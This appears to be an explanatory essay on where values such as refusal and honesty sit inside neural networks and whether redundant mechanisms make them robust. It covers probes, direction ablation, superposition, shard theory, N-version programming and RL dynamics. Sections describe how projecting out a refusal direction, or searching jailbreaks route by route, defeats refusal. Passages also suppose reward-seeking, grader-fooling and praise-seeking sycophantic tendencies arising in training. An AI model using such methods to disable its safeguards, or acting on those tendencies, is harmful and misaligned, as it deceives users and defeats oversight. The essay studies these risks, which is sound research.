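# Where values are represented in neural networks, and whether redundancy makes them more robust

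## How a value can be stored in a neural network, and how researchers look for it

Training gives a neural network tendencies as well as skills. A chatbot that has gone through safety training declines to explain how to culture anthrax and admits when it does not know an answer, even in conversations very unlike its training examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained networks, want to know what produces such tendencies. Honesty or harmlessness might depend on a few parts of the network or be spread across thousands. If a single mechanism produces a value, then damage, further training or a cleverly worded prompt could disable it. The value might survive the loss of one mechanism if several can each produce it alone.

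In this research, a *value* is a network's lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, which researchers infer from its behaviour across many situations. Using the word does not imply that the network has experiences. A *goal* is narrower than a value. It is a particular outcome that the network's actions serve to bring about, such as reaching the exit of a maze. Most experiments on language models examine only one expression of a value, refusing harmful requests. A model can refuse reliably and still lie, so results about refusal do not necessarily apply to honesty, or even to harmlessness in general.

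Ordinary behaviour does not show how a network stores a value. Imagine two chatbots that both refuse every harmful request in a test of a thousand. The first computes one internal quantity, roughly "this request is harmful", and refuses whenever it is high. The second has separate detectors for weapons, fraud, stalking and so on, and each detector triggers refusal by its own route. Deleting the one quantity from the first chatbot leaves a model that refuses nothing, while deleting one detector from the second stops it refusing requests on that topic only. To find out which kind of chatbot they have, researchers have to examine its internals and disable parts of them.

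### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process the tokens through a stack of *layers*. For every token the network keeps a running vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it:

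new h = h + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP)

where h is the residual stream. An *attention head* copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a layer has dozens of them. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and consists of *neurons*. A neuron computes one number from the stream, its *activation*, then adds that number times a fixed vector of its own back into the stream. More loosely, researchers use "activations" for all the numbers a network computes on a given input, as opposed to its *weights*, which training sets once and which stay the same from input to input.

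Even a fairly small open model like Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons, 12,288 in each of its 36 layers, according to the website *Neuron Persona Library*.

Each part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, where it remains as a term in a sum unless a later part cancels it. Many heads and neurons can therefore write the same property, and any later layer can read it.

### Three meanings of "where"

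"Where is honesty in this model?" can mean three things: which activations researchers can use to tell whether the model is about to lie, which activations they can change to alter how honestly it behaves, or which weights they can edit to make such a change permanent.

The three questions can have different answers. A network can contain readable information that nothing downstream uses, just as a car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel but bending its needle does nothing to the engine. The second and third questions can also have different answers. Researchers who edited individual facts in language models found that the layers where activations mattered most were a poor guide to the layers where an edit worked best. Calling a value "localised" (carried by few parts) or "distributed" (carried by many) is therefore meaningful only if the claim specifies which of the three questions it answers and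 how the network is divided into parts.

### Reading and changing activations

The basic reading tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier. The researcher records the vector h at some layer for many examples, labels each one as harmful or harmless, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the harmful examples and near 0 for the others. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results; σ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

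A cruder tool, the *difference of means*, needs no fitting:

r = (average of h over harmful examples) − (average of h over harmless examples)

Dividing r by its length gives a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which the property varies. A probe and the difference of means often give somewhat different directions. The difference of means is the average shift between the two groups, whereas a probe can rely on a tiny shift where the activations have little noise, because that separates the groups just as well. A very accurate probe can therefore give a direction that works poorly for changing behaviour. Both methods also pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If all the harmful examples are questions and the harmless ones are statements, r partly reflects whether the text is a question.

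Some methods of reading a network's activations also need no labels. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains one, the *logit lens*, which applies the network's output stage directly to the residual stream h at a middle layer. The result, W_U · norm(h), shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

To find out whether a property does any work, researchers remove it. Any such removal or overwriting is an *ablation*. For a direction r of length 1, *ablation by projection* is

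h′ = h − (r · h) r

Afterwards r · h′ is exactly zero, and everything perpendicular to r is unchanged. Zeroing one neuron is the special case in which r points along that neuron's axis. To remove several directions at once, the researcher first makes them perpendicular to each other, since otherwise the formula subtracts their overlap twice. Because a later layer can write the property back in, researchers often repeat the projection at every layer. They can also build the projection into the weights by replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − r(rᵀW), so that the network cannot write along r.

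*Steering* goes the other way and adds the direction:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α pushes behaviour towards the property and a negative one pushes it away. The size of α greatly affects what the result means. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed the stream in both directions along the output vector of every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. For example, it claimed to be a smallpox virus under a positive push along the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7. The pushes were as large as 1.25 times the typical length of the whole stream vector. Such results show what a strong push along a vector can do to a model, but they are weak evidence that the neuron affects the model's identity in normal use.

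### One direction, four thousand neurons

Whether a value is stored in few parts or many depends on what counts as a part, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and "this request is harmful" varies along a direction r of length 1 with an equal share in each neuron. The squares of the entries must sum to 1, so each entry is 1/√4096, or 1/64.

Suppose a harmful request shifts the activations of 64 neurons by 8 units along r, a direction of length 1 that weights every neuron equally. Each neuron then moves by only 1 unit. If each neuron also varies independently by about 1 unit for unrelated reasons, the shift from a single request is hard to detect in any one neuron. A probe along r detects it easily because it measures the full shift of 8 units against variation of about 1.

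Zeroing 41 neurons at random, 1 percent of the layer, leaves the direction with 4,055/4,096 of its squared length, or 99 percent, and reduces the shift from 8 to 7.92. Even with half the neurons zeroed, a shift of 4 remains, and the wobble shrinks to 0.7. But projecting out the direction, by subtracting (r · h) r, reduces the shift to zero while changing each neuron by only about an eighth of a unit.

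So the property is spread over every neuron in the layer but lies along a single direction, r. Random damage to neurons has little effect on a network like this, but someone who knows r can remove the property.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, stores the result in two neurons, and answers "true" when the two activations sum to more than 1.8. This gives the correct answer for all four possible input pairs.

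To test whether the first neuron holds the first input, researchers can run the network on (0, 1), overwrite the first neuron with its value on (1, 1), and see whether the answer flips to "true", as it should if the neuron holds that input. This is called an *interchange intervention* or activation patching. The first neuron goes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false". The first neuron therefore does not hold the first input on its own. But if researchers rotate the two activations back by 20 degrees, overwrite the first rotated number with its value on (1, 1), and rotate forward again, the answer flips as it should. The network stores the inputs along directions at an angle to the neurons, which could not be seen from its outputs, even though they were all correct. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues find the rotation by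 gradient descent. When they did this on a network trained to judge whether two pairs match in being equal or unequal, every intervention gave the result that the hypothesised algorithm predicted.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, instead of a rotation, then under mild assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights, which can't perform any task, scored perfectly as implementations of an algorithm for working out who received what in a sentence. A claim that a value is stored in certain coordinates is therefore informative only if the map is simple. In practice researchers use linear maps, which assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and some concepts seem to violate that assumption.

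Simple tools can mislead as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, and even causal analyses, produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers can guard against such errors by running the same analysis on an untrained network, or on a random direction of the same size, and seeing how much of the result remains. Studies of values vary in how far they do this.

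### Composition and superposition

Chris Olah, a founder of the field, considers the 4,096-neuron example the trivial kind of distributed representation, because it stops being distributed when the axes are rotated. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to separate two other kinds that people tend to confuse. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes.

A purely local code has one neuron for each of the sixteen colour-shape pairs. A *compositional* code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight in all, so a green square switches on two of them. This representation is distributed, but each neuron still has a plain meaning. A dense code numbers the pairs from 0 to 15 and writes the number in binary, which takes only four neurons, none of which means anything by itself. Olah calls this last strategy *superposition*, meaning that the network represents more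 features than it has neurons.

The two strategies share the same limited capacity, so using more of one leaves less for the other. A network with m on-off neurons can represent about m features that combine freely, or exponentially many that never occur together, though reading out the latter takes a non-linear step. A network can mix the two strategies when most features are off most of the time. For example, neurons A and B together might represent "green" and neurons D and E together might represent "square", while the same neurons also form other pairs that represent other features.

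Because of superposition, removing one value from a network can also damage other features. Two features packed into too small a space have directions that are not quite perpendicular. If unit vectors r and s represent those directions, projecting out r also removes part of s, leaving 1 − (r · s)² of its squared length. With an overlap of 0.1, s loses 1 percent. The loss may be larger across thousands of overlaps, and a model that stops refusing after an ablation may have lost other things too.

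A probe can succeed even when the network has no single representation of what the probe detects. In the local code, a probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and the rest, yet Olah notes that it would be odd to say this network has a feature for red. Similarly, a probe for "harmful request" could work very well on the second chatbot from the start of the section by adding up its detectors for weapons, fraud and stalking. The researcher would then report one representation of harmfulness where the network has a dozen narrower ones.

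### Whether single neurons are good units after all

Superposition shaped the field's tools. Anthropic (2023) explained the reasoning: neurons are the obvious unit, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, like the neuron in an image classifier that fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. If the network has folded many features into few neurons, someone has to unfold them. The usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

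f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f lists how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and the columns of W_d are the directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f, which keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while few entries are active. The resulting dictionary depends on λ and on the dictionary's size, which makes it hard to count the representations of a value.

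Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity, including features that are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. The toy network with the 20-degree rotation has features like this.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata made a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. About 7 percent have two related functions,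 and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

Cammarata helped find the early example that made superposition famous, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. On this account, much of the apparent jumble comes from a neuron's original job expanding. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation is counted and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as a precise score.

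The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer numbers for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. On every token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

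Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring 23 open models with the same permitted rise in error, 2.9 percent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across the Gemma 3 family, but a far larger number, rising from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original figure is also less striking if one counts the expert that is always on, because the model in the companion study then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule. As of late November, nobody outside Goodfire, Cammarata's company, had tested the 90 percent estimate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also cautions that the leading laboratories do not publish their architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

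The most useful result on where values are located may be one about facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password cracker John the Ripper, so it seems to have two functions when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output. Yet making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which carried concepts related to that fact. So even if every neuron had one clear function, a value could still depend on hundreds of them.

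Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more relevant to values. They picked out neurons to detect harmful text and to steer behaviour. The neurons steered about as well as trained directions, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what one would expect if single neurons each represent part of the property and a trained direction combines more of those parts.

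### Telling a copy from a backup

A network has *multiplicity* if it contains more than one internal representation of a value. For example, a researcher might find two directions in a chatbot, in different layers, that both track whether a request is harmful. *Functional redundancy* is a stronger property, which means that the related behaviour persists when any one of those representations is removed. Similarly, an aircraft with two engines has multiplicity, but it has functional redundancy only if it can fly on one.

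Researchers can check fairly easily whether a network represents a value more than once. They train a probe, project out its direction, and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe also succeeds, there was a second readable representation. The result is harder to interpret. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random subsets of neurons in image classifiers. On a task with ten categories, a probe on a random fifth of the neurons in one network's last hidden layer came within 5 percent of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer. They could discard 90 percent of the neurons and keep nine tenths of the full performance on that task, but could discard only 20 percent when the task was to tell apart 102 kinds of flower.

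Being able to read a value from many subsets of neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the network holds backup copies of it. In the 4,096-neuron example, the value is stored along only one direction, yet a random fifth of the neurons still shows a shift of about 3.6 against a wobble of 1, which is enough for a newly trained probe to read. Thousands of subsets can be readable in this way even though projecting out that one direction would erase the value from all of them. Nanda and colleagues also trained a new probe for each subset, whereas the network's later layers rely on fixed weights that were trained to read the whole layer.

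Testing for functional redundancy requires ablation. Researchers first remove each known representation alone, then remove all of them together. With two representations, A and B, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Without A | Without B | Without both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| survives | survives | fails | Functional redundancy: either one is enough |
| fails | survives | fails | A does the work and B is an idle copy |
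| fails | fails | fails | The behaviour needs both |
| survives | survives | survives | Something unknown carries it, or neither was in use |

Experimenters are tempted to skip removing A and B together, but without that test they can't tell the first row from the last. If a refusal survives the loss of A, B may be serving as a backup, or the refusal may never have depended on A.

Some newer methods include joint removal from the start. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into many small pieces that sum to the original weights. For each input, they sort the pieces into needed and unneeded, and require the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most harm. Two pieces that back each other up could both seem unneeded if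 removed one at a time, but they cannot both count as unneeded under this rule, because removing both changes the output. So far the method has worked on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, where it found single attention computations spread over several heads. Nobody has yet used it to look for a value.

Real results are less clear-cut than those in the table. A value can partly survive an ablation, so researchers compare refusal rates instead of recording only whether the model still refuses. A model that produces gibberish after an ablation has also stopped refusing, so researchers need to test its other abilities to distinguish a specific loss of refusal from general damage. Later parts of a network sometimes compensate for part of the loss of an earlier one. This effect, called *self-repair*, can make a representation look less important than it was.

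Passing the test does not make a value safe, either. The researcher removes A and B one at a time, but a jailbreak prompt or a round of retraining could disable both at once, for example by corrupting an earlier signal that both depend on. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and removing one representation at a time will never reveal it.

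## The theoretical case for and against relying on many separate mechanisms

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of twelve online essays, gives the best-known reasons to expect that a value consists of many mechanisms rather than one. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an update then strengthens the computations behind the rewarded action. Safety researchers often reasoned about such systems by asking what an agent trying to maximise its reward would do. Turner objected that nothing in the procedure gives the agent that aim, because the update only makes certain computations more likely to run again in similar situations.

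Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for every piece of rubbish in its bin. Early in training it happens to grab a can in the middle of its camera view, and the update strengthens the link from "rubbish ahead" to "grab". Later updates strengthen other links, such as the one from "lunch is over" to "check under the tables". None of these computations needs to represent the reward. In shard theory, a *shard* is a set of such computations that led to reward in the past and that particular contexts activate. According to the theory, the robot values a clean floor by having shards like these, without storing the goal "clean floor" in a central place.

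Pope and Turner meant this first as an account of people, who come to value things that did not exist while humans evolved, such as old photographs. Applying it to artificial networks is more speculative. The claim that training strengthens whatever preceded reward nearly describes the algorithm itself, so it is hard to name an observation that would refute it, and Turner has conceded that "theory" may have been the wrong word. The testable claim is that a trained network contains several goal-related parts that researchers can find and alter separately, as Turner and others later tried to do in a small maze-solving network. Researchers still use the theory's vocabulary. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends describing language models by the context-triggered computations that influence their actions, because such terms may match how training works.

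### How sound a value has to be

If a value consists of thousands of fragments, some of them will be faulty. Turner argued in one of the essays that this often does no harm, using the example of a person who values candy. One fragment makes the person reach for candy when it comes into view. Another makes getting candy a subgoal when the person is hungry and candy seems obtainable, and a third makes the person's mouth water at the word "candy". The person would still value candy after losing the third fragment, or many others, or if the fragments changed somewhat in strength.

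On Turner's account, the importance of the fragments depends on how strongly they influence decisions, how wide a range of situations activates them, and how often those situations come up. A bad fragment can also be harmless if it is rarely activated. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, his other values will lead him to stay away from the house and try to get rid of the flaw.

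The opposing view is that even a slightly wrong value is disastrous in a capable agent, because of the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose an agent scores plans that are in fact equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average error in the top score is about 1.5 with ten plans, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million. The more plans the agent searches, the more its choice reflects errors in the scoring, and a powerful enough search will find any serious flaw in the scoring rule.

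Turner accepts this for agents that search for whatever plan scores highest, but denies that an agent with values must search this way. Suppose a mother could make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. If he cares about working hard, he has no such reason, and he has a reason to drop any train of thought that he foresees will end in idleness. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds can predict that simulating a manipulative superintelligence would yield few diamonds, and so not do it.

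Whether this reply works depends on how the agent makes decisions. Some systems do contain a learned grader and search against it. MuZero, a game-playing program, looks ahead for moves that its own network predicts will lead to high value. The reply also covers only the agent's own planning. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot is doing the kind of search that Turner's agent avoids, and the chatbot cannot prevent that search.

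### Disputes, mergers and takeovers

Separate mechanisms will sometimes favour different actions. Suppose a user shows a bad poem to a chatbot that has some computations favouring candour and others favouring comfort. In a transformer, their contributions add up in the residual stream, so no separate component has to choose between them. In a simplified case, the candour computations add 3 to the score of an honest reply and the comfort computations add 2 to the score of a flattering one, so the model replies honestly. If the user mentions that the poem is about a dead parent, the comfort computations might add 4 instead, and the model would flatter.

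Training adjusts these strengths only for conflicts that arise during training, so the outcome of an unfamiliar conflict depends on strengths that were never tested against each other. A defender of shard theory can answer that people live this way too, and that parts that have often conflicted will have workable relative strengths. That seems right for familiar situations. But because the outcome depends on relative strengths, an attacker can defeat a value without removing it, and in the example a change of 2 units is enough.

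A second worry is that a sufficiently reflective agent would settle its internal conflicts and adopt one consistent ranking of outcomes. It has a reason to do so, because an agent that prefers A to B in one mood and B to A in another will pay to swap them back and forth and end up poorer by its own standards. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that agents whose whole intelligence serves a fixed goal still deserve central attention. Such an agent might even lose its old habits, since a good planner no longer needs them. A small change in one of its few remaining goals could then change nearly everything it does.

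A commenter on that essay replies that it conflates how an agent's motivations fit together with what they aim at. Training might produce a single fixed-goal agent, a bundle of reflexes, competing control loops or a hierarchy of subagents, and knowing which would not tell us its goals. This weakens the worry somewhat. A divided agent could settle its conflicts by a bargain that gives every value some weight in the final ranking, so it could become unified without losing values. It would still lose its backups, because if one planner uses one stored ranking, damage to either affects every value at once.

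The last possibility is that a distorted part becomes dominant. An agent's behaviour partly determines which situations it meets in training, and so which of its computations get stronger. Suppose a chatbot has a part that favours praise from users over being useful to them. If that part steers conversations towards topics where praise is easy, it earns more reward and gets stronger. The same loop can protect a good value by keeping the agent away from situations that would strengthen competing ones, much as someone who never tries a cigarette never develops a smoking habit. Whether the loop strengthens good or distorted values depends on which parts are strong early on and what the reward actually measures, not on having many parts.

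### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose that a chatbot does have several separate routes to refusing a harmful request, any one of which is enough. If there are three routes and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests independently of the others, all three miss the same request with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

This hundredfold improvement over a single route is the main attraction of redundancy, and it depends entirely on the word "independently". Now suppose that a fifth of each route's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Each route still misses 10 percent of requests, but 2 percentage points of that come from the shared cause and 8 from causes of its own. The chance that all three fail becomes roughly

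0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or 2.05 percent.

That is twenty times worse than independence predicts, even though each route alone performs exactly as before. Almost all of the total comes from the shared cause, so adding routes hardly helps. A fourth would lower the total only to 2.004 percent, whereas halving the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth would lower the total for three routes to about 1.07 percent.

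Extra routes can also make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests. If each of three routes independently misfires on 2 percent of harmless requests, and any one can trigger a refusal, the chatbot refuses 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, of them. Designers could instead require the routes to agree, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. A chatbot that needs all three routes to work before it can refuse is much worse at stopping harmful requests than one that needs only a single route.

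| Rule for refusing | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One route only | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three routes fires | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three fire | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three fire | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

All the figures for three routes in the table assume that the routes fail independently. Even then, a researcher who finds three harm-related directions in a model can't tell from the count alone whether its refusals fail on 0.1 percent or 27.1 percent of harmful requests, because the failure rate depends on how later layers combine the directions.

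In shard theory too, thousands of fragments can fail together if they all rely on one concept and that concept fails. Turner's candy-lover can lose many fragments and still value candy, but Turner adds that the concept of candy must stay roughly intact. If the concept of a flower replaced it, the person might end up eating flowers when hungry.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, a method from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. The engineers hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Redundancy had worked well for hardware, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the comparison is risky because parts that wear out physically can fail independently,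 whereas software fails because of mistakes in its design.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of that assumption. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

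Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, a difference of about a hundred standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

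Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures, given their failure rates, would have been about 0.3. The two programmers were at different universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap.

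Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong with a computer's limited precision. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so programs can share a fault and still fail mostly on different inputs. Programs with different faults may also fail on the same inputs, since Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make mistakes.

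The programmers were students, and most had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. This is a possible objection to the experiment, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. They limited their own conclusion to this one application. They claimed that the gain from using several versions can be much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless.

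The result does not transfer directly to networks, whose internal routes have no separate authors. If anything, the case for independence is weaker there, because the routes develop inside one network, are trained on the same data, and read from the same residual stream. The issue has also returned in software. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so easy to produce that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program written to one specification.

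Testing can reveal dependence only when failures are common enough to count. With the three refusal routes above, researchers could detect the shared cause using a thousand harmful prompts, because it would produce about twenty joint failures, compared with about one under independence. If each route missed only 1 percent of requests, independence would predict one joint failure in a million, and a test of a thousand prompts would be far too small to confirm it. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability safety-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

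### Identical copies and different structures

Engineers usually respond to shared faults by making the backups different from each other. Biologists call the natural version *degeneracy*. *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, uses the term for structurally different elements that can do the same job, and reserves "redundancy" for identical elements that do the same job, such as two identical copies of a gene. The genetic code is degenerate because six different three-letter sequences all specify the amino acid leucine. The immune system is also degenerate because antibodies of different shapes can bind to the same invader. Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

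Functional redundancy, as defined earlier, covers both near-identical copies of a mechanism and mechanisms that work differently, but the two protect against different things. Suppose two layers of a chatbot each write "this request is harmful" along the same direction r. If one layer fails, the other can still trigger refusal, but projecting r out at every layer removes both signals. Suppose instead that one mechanism detects dangerous topics in the user's request and another detects dangerous content in the answer as the model writes it. The first mechanism might miss a request in code while the second still detects the dangerous content in the answer.

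Even this arrangement has shared weak points. Both mechanisms might depend on the model's knowledge that a certain compound is toxic. The two programs that failed together on 323 inputs were also different structures doing the same job. Differences between mechanisms help only if they extend to whatever causes the failures. Knight and Leveson describe how hardware designers study the ways parts could fail together and then change the design to prevent it. They mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

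### Random damage and a searching adversary

So far the arithmetic has treated failures as chance events, but an attacker can keep trying until one occurs. If each attempt succeeds independently with the probabilities above, an attacker needs 7 attempts for an even chance of getting past one route, 34 for three routes with the shared cause, and 693 for three independent routes. Independence still helps a lot, but a computer can make 693 attempts very quickly.

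A skilled attacker also learns from attempts that partly succeed. A lock with three ten-position dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief needs at most 30 trials. Similarly, an attacker who can see which refusal routes a prompt has triggered can find a disguise that works against one route, keep it, and move on to the next. The numbers of attempts needed for the three routes then add instead of multiplying. This assumes that the disguises do not interfere with each other, which may be false. For example, a story that hides the topic of a request might make another route more likely to trigger.

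An attacker with access to the activations has an even easier job. Suppose three routes read three perpendicular directions, and a harmful request shifts the activations by 8 units along each. To cancel one shift takes a change of length 8. To cancel all three takes a change of length

√(8² + 8² + 8²) = 8√3 ≈ 13.9.

Tripling the number of routes therefore makes the required change only 73 percent longer, and a hundred routes would make it ten times longer. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, blocking three directions leaves 4,093 untouched. Someone who can only write prompts has much less control, because not every change in the activations can be produced by a text. Even so, redundancy can make random damage a hundred times less likely to cause failure, as in this example, while adding much less to the work of an attacker who knows what to remove.

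Robustness against an adversary depends mainly on whether any single input, edit or round of retraining can defeat every route at once, and on how hard it is to find. An average failure rate over ordinary requests doesn't measure either. Turner's factors have the same limit, because a fragment's rarity protects the holiday-home man only as long as nobody else is trying to get him into the house.

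### What training tends to produce

Training, rather than a network's designers, usually determines how many mechanisms a value will have. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reduces the problem to two influences on whether a computation spreads: whether it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it, and how likely it was to arise in the first place. Many different computations can produce the same good behaviour, so how likely each was to arise matters a great deal.

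A simple form of reinforcement learning shows how. Suppose a model chooses between strategies, using strategy i with probability p_i, and keeps a preference score z_i for each. The average update is

Δz_i = η p_i (R_i − R̄),

where η is the learning rate, R_i is the strategy's reward and R̄ is the average reward over all strategies. Let strategy A start at 30 percent and strategy B at 1 percent, let both earn a reward of 1, and let everything else earn 0. Then A's score rises thirty times as fast as B's, although B is just as good. As A takes over, R̄ approaches 1 and the push on B shrinks towards zero. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics. They are a reason to doubt that training will build a backup. Once one strategy reliably earns the reward, hardly any pressure remains to develop another.

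*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare local skills, each useful in one environment, with *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and does that. In this toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the conditions where local skills dominate and those where reward-seeking does is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

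A simplified calculation shows the same pattern. Under the update rule above, a rare strategy's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability, so the time it takes to become common is inversely proportional to its starting probability. With K environments and a fixed amount of training, each local skill receives 1/K of the updates, while a fully general strategy benefits from all of them. If local skills start at probability q and the general strategy at p, the general strategy becomes common first when K is greater than q/p. For q = 10 percent and p = 0.1 percent, this requires more than 100 environments. If the general strategy starts ten times rarer, it requires more than 1,000.

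The calculation assumes that what the model learns in one environment transfers completely to the others. The same calculation applies to any general strategy, good or bad. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one commenter observes that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. A general tendency to be honest could benefit from varied training in the same way, if honesty earns reward in most of the environments.

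*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

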